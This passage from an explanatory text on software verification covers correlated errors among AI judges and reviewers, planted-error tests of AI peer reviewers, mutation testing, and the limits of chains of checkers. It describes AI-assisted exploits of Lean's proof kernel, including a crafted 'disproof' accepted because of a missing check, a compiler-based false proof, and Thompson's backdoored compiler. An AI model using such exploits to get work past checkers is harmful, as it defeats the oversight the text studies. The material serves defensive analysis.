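The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to the judges' correlated errors. Unanimous approval by several models is weaker evidence than it looks, because when all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

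People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the models' errors may be defensible answers. But differences in how much people disagreed about each pair explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. Human annotators' errors were also less correlated than the models'. Models seem to share difficulties that people don't have. This is a reason to include a person among the checkers, even if that person finds no more errors than a model would.

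Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found shared errors across hundreds of models answering multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so the comparison with random choice exaggerates how alike the models are. The overlap still makes it risky to use one model to check another, since a reviewer that makes the same mistake will accept the result. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself for this reason.

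Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Later evidence on whether stronger models share more errors is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but they measured whether programs failed the same tests, not whether models gave the same wrong answer. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, which used models from early 2026 such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, every agent except Codex produced at least one program with failures. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so how much their errors overlap is unknown.

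### A second review by the same model or by another

Song's experiment (see the section on provenance for its records) tests the choice a company faces when it can afford two machine reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted 150 errors in them. The reviewers included Claude in a fresh session and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%), a statistically significant difference. But the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song could compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on 145 errors. The mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

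The two models also missed many of the same errors. In the mixed pair, GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude had found (63%), but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed (31%). GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors, so a company that expected it to find the same share of the errors Claude missed would expect too much. If the two models' misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85.

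Overlap can also mislead a company that tries to estimate how many errors remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many of a second catch already have marks. Song's figures show what happens if the same method is applied to

 errors. Claude found 35 of the 64 errors that GPT-5.4 found, which suggests a recall of 55% for Claude. Since Claude found 56 errors, the estimated total is 102, and the pair appears to have found 83% of them. In fact there were 150, and the pair had found 57%. The method fails because errors that one model finds tend to be easy for the other.

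Independence is even harder to establish when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A company would face the same problem if it multiplied three checkers' small miss rates to claim that one defect escapes in a million changes.

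Song's experiment is reasonable evidence that a second model can help, but not a reliable estimate of how much. It is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and all the material was in Korean. An automatic matcher decided whether a comment had found a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, and the headline comparison uses the best run. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

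### A bug that passed every check at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained why users had found the company's coding agent less capable. One cause was a change released on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the agent's older reasoning once, to save money. Instead, a bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn of that session, so the agent became forgetful and repeated itself.

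The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. All of these seemingly different checks missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The bug also involved several systems, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

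Anthropic later tested its code reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the other repositories it needed, while Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that both the reviewer's ability and its information mattered. But this is one case, and the people who chose the repositories already knew what the bug was.

Of the other two causes, one was a deliberate decision to have the agent reason less by default, which Anthropic reversed after users complained. The other was an instruction to write shorter answers, which passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them. Running the original evaluations more times would probably not have helped, because they had shown no problem.

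A post-mortem starts from an error that got through, so it can't show how often these checks work. Anthropic's checks may have stopped many other bugs before release. But the case does show that many checks can all miss the same error.

### What makes two checkers different

The best way to make checkers more independent depends on where the error came from. In the earlier example, the migration agent multiplies every amount by one hundred because it follows an old internal note that all currencies have two decimal places.

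**A fresh context** keeps the reviewer from seeing the conversation in which the agent concluded that its approach was sound. But a fresh reviewer that reads the same internal note will probably make the same mistake about yen. In Song's data, a fresh context alone did not significantly improve reviews. Fresh reviews had an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original session. A repeated review in the same session did worse, at 21.7%.

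**A different model** may have learned in training that yen have no decimals, and so treat the note as doubtful. But it has to be a capable model. In Song's experiment, the cheapest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 24.0%, no better than the model that had written the work. Even a capable model may follow a company's own documentation over what it learned in training.

Giving reviewers **different information** directly addresses the cause of shared errors. A reviewer that has the card company's instructions can see that they contradict the note. Withholding information can also help. The Selenium task showed that a comment and a description can mislead every reviewer that reads them, so one reviewer could examine the code before seeing either. However, Song found no consistent benefit from withholding the requirements, and a reviewer without the ticket can't notice that a feature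 is missing. The company could give one reviewer the full explanation and the other only the code and the card company's instructions.

Checking by a different method may avoid the problem altogether. The dry run exposes the inflated Japanese payments regardless of what anyone has read about decimals. This is why a test and a reader often complement each other better than two readers do. But if the agent writes the test from the same note, the test will treat the inflated amount as correct and pass.

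**Different incentives** matter when checkers could find an error but have reasons not to look. If the manager who promised the migration by Friday also decides whether the reviewer gets a bonus, both have a reason to accept a weak explanation. The bookkeeper, who will have to correct any wrong payments, has a reason to ask for a better one. Models may have a similar problem when one model both writes and reviews the code, as at OpenAI. None of the experiments in this section measured the effect of incentives, so this argument rests mainly on long experience with separation of duties.

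Differences between checkers can also shrink over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen if the company writes a rule for every past incident and gives all its reviewers the same rules. Each reviewer would improve, but the remaining errors would increasingly be ones that no rule covers and every reviewer misses.

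### Whether extra checkers make people less careful

The calculations so far assume that adding a checker doesn't change how the others work. That is reasonable for a test but not for a person. Marta may read the refund code less closely if she knows that a machine has already reviewed it and a second engineer will read it after her.

Suppose Marta finds 80% of the errors on her own, and the company adds a machine reviewer that finds a third of the errors she misses. The share that escapes falls from 20% to 13.3%. If Marta relaxes and her recall drops to 70%, while the machine still finds a third of what she misses, the share is

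0.30 × ⅔ = 0.20,

and the benefit has disappeared. A modest loss of attention is enough to cancel the contribution of a useful machine reviewer.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, raised this concern about guards at nuclear facilities. He argued that adding guards, as many experts wanted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make a facility less secure in three ways. An extra guard may cause a failure that affects the whole system, for example by helping attackers. Guards may make less effort because they rely on one another, which he calls social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

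In a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect one another's performance. He added that the same issues arise almost anywhere an organisation decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that such effects are possible under its assumptions, but not how large they are among real guards or reviewers.

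At the software company that He and colleagues studied, careful human review became rarer as automated review spread. People may have relied on the machine, but they also had far more pull requests to review, and the figures don't show whether reliance or workload caused the decline. Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment gives more direct evidence that a usually reliable aid can make people miss events they would otherwise notice.

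Overcompensation is easier to see in the formula for escaped defects, N × d × (1 − r). If a new layer halves the share of errors that get through, (1 − r), and managers respond by doubling the number of changes, N, just as many errors escape as before. The managers may consider the extra output worthwhile, but they shouldn't say the new layer has made the company safer.

The company can reduce shirking by hiding the machine's comments until Marta has recorded her own. This takes some time, because she will sometimes report a problem that the machine has already found. But she can't assume the code is fine because the machine found nothing, and the company gets two separate lists to compare. For low-risk code, she could see the machine's comments from the start, since repeating its work there would leave her less time for the payment code.

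It also helps to make each person responsible for something specific. If Marta and a second engineer both approve "the refund change", each may expect the other to have examined the repeated requests. The company could instead make Marta responsible for the amounts and the second engineer responsible for what happens when a connection drops. Their reviews would overlap less, but each of them would know which part nobody else was going to check.

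## Who checks the checkers, and where the chain can stop

Even if Marta, the second engineer and the machine reviewer all approve the refund change, the company still has to decide how far to rely on their approval. It could hire a consultant to check Marta's reviews, but then it would need a reason to rely on the consultant. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Evron, 2009), a mailing-list thread about compilers, describes a chain of trust that continues "until at some point you take something on blind faith".

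The problem can be stated as an argument with three premises.

1. A company may trust a piece of work, or a checker, only after a checker it already trusts has passed it.
2. A chain of checkers may not return to a checker that is already in it.
3. A chain of checkers may not go on forever.

If the company trusts the refund change, a trusted checker must have passed it, another trusted checker must have passed that checker, and so on. This chain must either run in a circle or never end. The second and third premises rule out both, so the company is not allowed to trust anything.

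Philosophers discuss the same argument about beliefs, with reasons in place of checkers. Foundationalists reject the first premise, because they think some beliefs need no support from others. Coherentists reject the second, because they think beliefs can support one another. Infinitists reject the third and accept an endless chain of reasons.

Companies have four practical answers. They can test a checker on errors they planted themselves, or make it simple enough for people to verify directly. Both contradict the first premise, because the checker earns trust without a trusted checker above it. They can also give checkers reasons to check one another, which contradicts the second premise. Or they can recheck ever smaller samples, so that even an endless chain would be affordable, which contradicts the third. If a company stops such a chain when the next check costs more than it saves, it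 relies on a last checker that nobody has checked, which again contradicts the first premise. All four answers accept a tolerable chance of error instead of complete trust.

### Planting errors to measure a checker

A company can plant errors, as Song did, to find out how good a checker is without reviewing all its verdicts. Nobody has to judge whether these errors are real, because the company put them there.

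If the machine reviewer finds 30 of 40 planted errors, its estimated recall is 75%. With so few errors, the true figure could plausibly be between about 60% and 87%. Finding 300 of 400 would narrow the range to about 71–79%. Even a reviewer that finds all 40 might miss about 7% of such errors in the long run.

Three studies from 2026 tested AI reviewers of scientific papers this way. Papers combine data, calculations and prose, so they are more like the company's revenue analysis than its code.

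For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) used Claude to help plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for the models, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, but running the same model three times revealed nothing new.

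The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

He didn't measure false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers already had flaws, but nobody checked them.

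Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also measured false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and made four copies of each. They left one copy unchanged and normally put four errors in each of the others, one each in the citations, the numbers, the mathematics and the general text. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Three models from different companies judged whether each review had found the errors.

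The table shows six of the twelve systems. Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer, combines several models with tools for checking calculations and citations.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence instruction | 28.8% | 34.4% |
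| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on reviews | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The two versions of Claude Code used the same model and tools. On the astrophysics papers, the one with detailed instructions wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts to check claims, while the other wrote none. A company that tested its reviewer with one set of instructions and then used it with another could be badly wrong about the share of errors it catches.

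Averages also hide large differences between kinds of error. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, probably because its software forces it to open the cited papers. No other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have fetched the cited papers too, but never did. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on unchanged papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems.

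Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and confirmed that a reader could detect each one from evidence left in the manuscript. Two older open-weight models found only 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when they were also told to verify the claims. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

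These results don't give a recall figure for the newest models or for business reports, but they show that the company should test its own reviewer, with its own instructions, and count omissions separately. The company also needs a way to decide whether a comment matches a planted error. All three studies used models for this, so they relied on another checker. A person rechecked 63 of the judgements in Alharbi's study and agreed with 92.1% of them, while the human check by Zubeldia and colleagues covered a single paper. A company that plants only forty errors can have its staff read the comments instead of using a model.

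### Testing the tests

Tests are checkers too, and a program can check them by planting errors in the code. In mutation testing, a method from the 1970s, a tool makes one small change to the code, creating a "mutant", and runs the tests. If any test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. The tool then restores the code and tries another change. These are four possible mutants of the refund code.

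| Change to the code | Do the tests catch it? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Block a refund when the total reaches the payment, not only when it exceeds it | Yes | The test that returns every item covers this |
| Leave out the reference number when repeating a request | Yes | The dropped-connection test covers this |
| Accept a negative quantity | No | The company needs another test |
| Add up the list prices in reverse order | No | The result is the same, so there is no error to catch |

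Suppose the tool makes 120 mutants and the tests catch 96. Marta looks at the other 24 and finds that nine behave exactly like the original. The mutation score is then

96 / (120 − 9) = 86%.

The other 15 mutants are more useful than the score, because each one shows a fault that the tests would miss. No tool can always determine whether a mutant behaves like the original, so somebody has to look at the surviving mutants. The method also takes computing time. If each test run takes 30 seconds, 120 mutants take an hour.

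A high score doesn't mean that the code is right. If the agent had written refund code that pays back the list price, along with tests that expect the list price, those tests might catch every mutant. The score measures how well the tests detect changes to the code's present behaviour. Mutation testing also misses omissions, a weakness Litvak found in AI reviewers too. If the agent forgot about free delivery, no mutant would reveal it, because there would be no code to alter.

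### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make. To learn about real errors, the company can have a second person review a random sample of already reviewed changes without knowing the first verdict. The sample should include some rejected changes, because otherwise the second reviewer would know that a colleague had approved everything in it.

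Suppose the company approved 400 changes in a quarter and the second reviewer finds serious errors in two of the 40 sampled changes. At that rate, about 20 of the 400 would be faulty. If the second reviewer notices only 60% of such errors, the estimate rises to about 33. Because the sample contained so few errors, the true share of faulty changes could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%, even with a perfect second reviewer. Someone also has to decide who is right, but only for the changes on which the reviewers disagree.

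If two people review the same work separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of what both missed. This is capture–recapture, the ecologists' method that gave too low a total in Song's experiment. Suppose Marta finds 12 errors, the second engineer finds 10, and six are on both lists. Marta found six of the engineer's ten, which suggests that her recall is 60%. If her 12 errors are 60% of the total, then

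total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 16 different errors, so about four remain.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. Errors that are hard for everyone break this assumption. In the earlier example with 80 ordinary and 20 subtle errors, each reviewer finds 80 on average, and 73 of those are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 80 × 80 / 73, or about 88. The two reviewers have already found 87, so they would conclude that one error remains, when 13 do.

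The estimate can also be too high. If Marta focuses on amounts and the second engineer on dropped connections, their lists will barely overlap. With two shared errors instead of six, the formula would give 60 errors in total. The company should therefore use the formula only when both people have read the same material for the same purpose, and should normally treat the estimate as a minimum.

Planted errors can take the place of a second reviewer in estimating how many errors were missed. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75%, along with 30 real ones, there were probably 40 real errors and ten remain. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

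### Checkers simpler than the work

The chain can also end at a checker that people can verify completely. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes certifying programs, which take an input x and return an output y along with evidence for it, called a witness w. A separate checker accepts y only if w proves that y is correct for x.

The first example is a program that decides whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The bicycle-parts company would face this problem if it had two warehouses and a list of pairs of products that must not share a building.

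If a safe arrangement exists, the program returns it, and the checker confirms that each forbidden pair is split between the warehouses. If none exists, the program returns a ring with an odd number of products, each incompatible with the next. For example, degreaser might be incompatible with batteries, batteries with tyre sealant, and sealant with degreaser. If the degreaser goes into the first warehouse, the batteries have to go into the second, which puts the sealant in the first with the degreaser.

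The checker confirms that the ring is complete, has an odd number of products and uses only pairs from the list. It doesn't need to search for an arrangement, and its user doesn't need to know why every impossible case contains such a ring. The program that finds the answer can be as complicated as its developers like, and an AI could have written it.

This check works on every input the company uses, unlike a test with known answers. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 such algorithms. They add that a simple checker isn't enough, because users also have to understand why the witness proves the answer.

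For its revenue analysis, the company could ask the agent to return a witness along with the total. The witness would be a list that pairs each payment with one line of the card company's statement. A short program could check that every payment and every line appears exactly once and that the amounts match, without using the agent's query. But nobody can write a comparable witness for the claim that the shop needs single-item refunds.

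### Proof kernels and the software beneath them

A machine-checked proof is also a witness, so people who rely on the zlib proof don't need to read its 32,000 lines if they trust the program that checked them. In Lean, that program is the kernel. A much larger component, the elaborator, first turns what people write into a fully detailed proof. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Mario Carneiro explains that the elaborator has its own type checker, and that the kernel's separate check protects users if the elaborator has a bug.

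The kernel could have a bug too. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives three ways to deal with this: check the proof again with an independent program, prove the kernel correct in a further theory, or keep the kernel small enough for people to check. Developers have written several independent kernels, and according to Lean, a disagreement between them exposes a bug.

A proof shows that a statement follows from a theory, but the statement could still be false if the theory contradicts itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A further theory might prove it, but then that theory's consistency would need checking too. Mathematicians trust the usual theories partly because nobody has found a contradiction in them in decades of use.

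In 2026, people found faults in both Lean's kernel and the software beneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes giving a Claude agent the code of the verified zlib library to attack, with the proofs and documentation removed so that they would not discourage it. The agent used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs. In about 19 hours, they ran the library 105 million times and found no memory error in the verified code.

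They did find two faults outside it. The unverified part that reads ZIP file headers crashed on a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes. The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If a file gave n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was 2⁶⁴ + 23, which is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program copy in far more. Lean's release notes of 14 April 2026 confirm the overflow and contain a fix. The proof did not cover this fault because it assumed that the runtime worked.

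In July 2026, people found bugs in Lean's kernel. The release notes of 22 July describe one that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later Ramana Kumar, also using AI, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The kernel accepted it because of a missing check.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel. According to skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which reprints part of de Moura's account, nanoda's bug was unrelated to the official kernel's. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had adapted the affected part from it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the report. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 advise people who check potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

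More fixes followed. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 list two kernel bugs, only one of which nanoda shared. They also mention bugs in older versions of the library that Lean uses for large numbers, and a runtime fault that could corrupt the kernel's memory on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free.

Most of these exploits needed deliberately crafted input, so an ordinary proof about refunds is unlikely to trigger one. The risk is greater with an agent that keeps searching for anything the checker will accept, since AI models helped find several of these bugs. The company should check such an agent's proofs with up-to-date versions of at least two kernels that don't share code.

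Compilers can cause a similar problem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for a piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Using both results in one proof produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault; the proof had used an option that lets compiled code settle a step, which means trusting the compiler as well. A user can detect the use of this option by asking Lean to list the assumptions a proof relies on.

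### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Ken Thompson described a much worse compiler problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns the source code that people read into the machine code that computers run. Thompson altered one so that it added a secret way in when it compiled the login program, and added both alterations when it compiled a new version of itself. He could then remove every trace from the source code, so anyone who reviewed the source of either program would find nothing wrong.

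*Countering "Trusting Trust"*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, reports that Thompson tried this on an experimental victim. The victim never noticed, even when inspecting the machine code, because the compiler had also rigged the inspection tool.

In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) developed a way to detect the attack. The following procedure applies to a compiler that its developers built from its own source code, using an earlier copy of the compiler.

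1. Compile that source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare this second result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The compiler produced in step 1 will normally differ from the suspect compiler, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine code. But both come from the same source, so they should behave alike. When each compiles that source, the outputs should match, provided the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. Thompson's compiler would fail the comparison, because the unrelated compiler would not have added his alterations.

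Wheeler proved the method correct under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains that the second compiler only has to be free of anything that would interfere with this test, so it needn't be completely trustworthy. An attacker would need to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack.

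A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so people can review the source instead. It doesn't show that the source is harmless, and the hardware still has to be trusted. The method also has no close equivalent for language models. A model comes from training code and data, but nobody can read those to find out how it will judge a refund change, so rebuilding an identical model from them would prove little.

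### Paying the monitor to look

In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz pointed out that auctions and other systems of rules need an enforcer, who can take bribes. A second enforcer could watch the first, but someone would then have to watch the second, and so on. Hurwicz suggested that the chain could end with people whose own ethical standards lead them to enforce the rules even when nobody checks all their work.

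Checkers may need less virtue if they check each other in a circle. Marta reviews the refund code, and the bookkeeper finds some of her mistakes when reconciling the month's payments. If the bookkeeper gets the sums wrong, people will blame the refund code, so Marta has a reason to find the bookkeeper's mistake. The arrangement works because each of them loses something by covering for the other, but it fails if they agree to keep quiet.

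Reviewers are harder to motivate when the work they check almost never contains a serious error, because approving everything unread will nearly always look right. To address this, the economist David Rahman proposed in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) that the employer occasionally and secretly ask the worker to do the job badly. The employer then knows what the reviewer should report and can pay the reviewer according to whether the report is correct.

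In a simplified version, the company plants an error in a share μ of the changes and pays Marta a bonus B for each one she finds. Careful reading costs her c in time and effort. She finds a planted error with probability r if she reads carefully and s if she skims. Careful reading is worthwhile for her if

μ × B × (r − s) ≥ c.

If the company plants an error in 5% of changes, careful reading costs $30, and Marta would find 80% of errors by reading carefully but only 20% by skimming, the bonus has to be at least 30 / (0.05 × 0.6) = $1,000. It would have to be $5,000 with planted errors in 1% of changes, and $50,000 with planted errors in 0.1%. The average bonus per change stays at $40, so in principle the company can plant errors as rarely as it likes, but few companies would pay anyone $50,000 for one comment.

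Marta must not be able to tell which changes contain planted errors, and those changes must never go live. The release program could keep a secret list of their hashes and block them even if she approves them.

The scheme also needs an employer who runs it honestly. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz answered the question of who monitors the monitor differently. They proposed letting the monitor keep what is left after everyone else has been paid. This makes the monitor an owner, who loses their own money if they neglect the checking.

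These incentives don't work directly on models. A machine reviewer earns no wages, can't lose its job and bears no liability, so a bonus for finding a planted error won't make it read more carefully. During training, its developer can reward it for finding such errors, which changes how it behaves later. A company that uses the model can only measure its performance and decide what to do with the result.

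Two models that check each other face no consequences for missing an error, so the incentives have to apply to people and firms. If the company can end the contract when the reviewer's recall falls below an agreed level, the seller has a reason to keep improving the reviewer. The company should supply the planted errors and keep them secret, because a seller can tune its model to a public benchmark. The engineer who decides which changes the model may approve on its own can also be held accountable for that decision.

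### What endless checking would cost

Suppose the company spends 100 hours a month on reviews. A second level of reviewers rechecks a random tenth of that work, a third level rechecks a tenth of what the second did, and so on forever. If checking an item costs the same at each level, the total cost relative to the first level is

1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11.

If the first level of review takes 100 hours and each later level rechecks a tenth of the work of the level below, an endless chain would take about 111 hours. All the levels above the first would together add only about 11 hours. In practice, the higher levels soon have little to check. If the first level reviews 100 changes a month, the fourth rechecks one change every ten months.

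The total cost depends on how expensive senior reviewers are. If checking an item costs k times as much at each level as at the one below, an endless chain costs 1 / (1 − 0.1k) times as much as the first level alone. With k = 5, that is twice as much. With k = 10, every level costs as much as the first, so the total is infinite.

The series limits the cost of review but not the number of errors that escape. If the first level misses 20% of errors, reviewers at the second level see only a tenth of those. Higher levels draw their samples from that tenth, so nobody rechecks the other nine tenths. Even if every reviewer above the first level were perfect, 18% of the errors would escape. If they all shared the first reviewer's blind spots, all 20% would escape.

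Rechecking a sample is useful mainly for the information it provides. The company could decide in advance that if rechecking 40 of 400 approved changes reveals two or more serious errors, it will review the other 360 again. If the second reviewer notices every serious error, the rule would trigger this wider review about 92% of the time when 10% of the changes are faulty, 60% of the time when 5% are, and only 6% of the time when 1% are. The rule limits error somewhat, but the cost is no longer fixed at 1.11 times that of the first level.

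The expected-loss rule also applies to each new level of checking. A manager who audits one review a month might discover that Marta's replacement approves changes without reading them, which could justify an hour of work. A second person checking the manager's twelve audits a year would have to expect a similar saving, which is unlikely at a company this size.

### Facts from outside the chain

A chain of checks can end at a fact that doesn't depend on a checker's opinion. If the revenue analysis gives $1.38 million but the bank received $1.20 million, further reviews of the analysis won't change the amount received. Somebody still has to read the bank statement correctly and allow for fees and refunds. Some facts of this kind also take a long time to appear.

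| Outside fact | What it can show | Usual delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money received from the card company | Whether recorded payments arrived | Days | Refunds that the company owes but never sent |
| Customers' reports | Refunds that are late or too small | Days to weeks | Refunds that are too large |
| Behaviour of the live system | Crashes, and refunds above a set limit | Minutes | Anything that nobody monitors |
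| Stock left over after spring | Whether the managers ordered too much | Months | Whether the analysis or the weather was to blame |

Customers who are refunded too little will complain, but few will report being refunded too much. A company that judged its refund code only by complaints would gradually learn to prevent underpayments but not overpayments, so companies have to look for overpayments themselves.

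The longer an error goes unchecked, the more damage it can do. If a company sends 40 refunds a day and reconciles them monthly, about 1,200 may go out before anyone finds a fault. Reconciling every night reduces that to about 40.

Delay also limits what the company can learn about its checkers. If it replaces the model behind its machine reviewer every two months but errors take three months to surface, it never has a complete record for the version it is using. Planted errors are a worse guide to real mistakes than customers' complaints, but the company can see the same day whether a checker caught them.

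Sometimes the company can get the outside fact early. On the first day after the migration, while the old column still exists, an employee could buy an inner tube from the Japanese shop for ¥900, return it, and see whether the software tries to refund ¥900 or ¥90,000.
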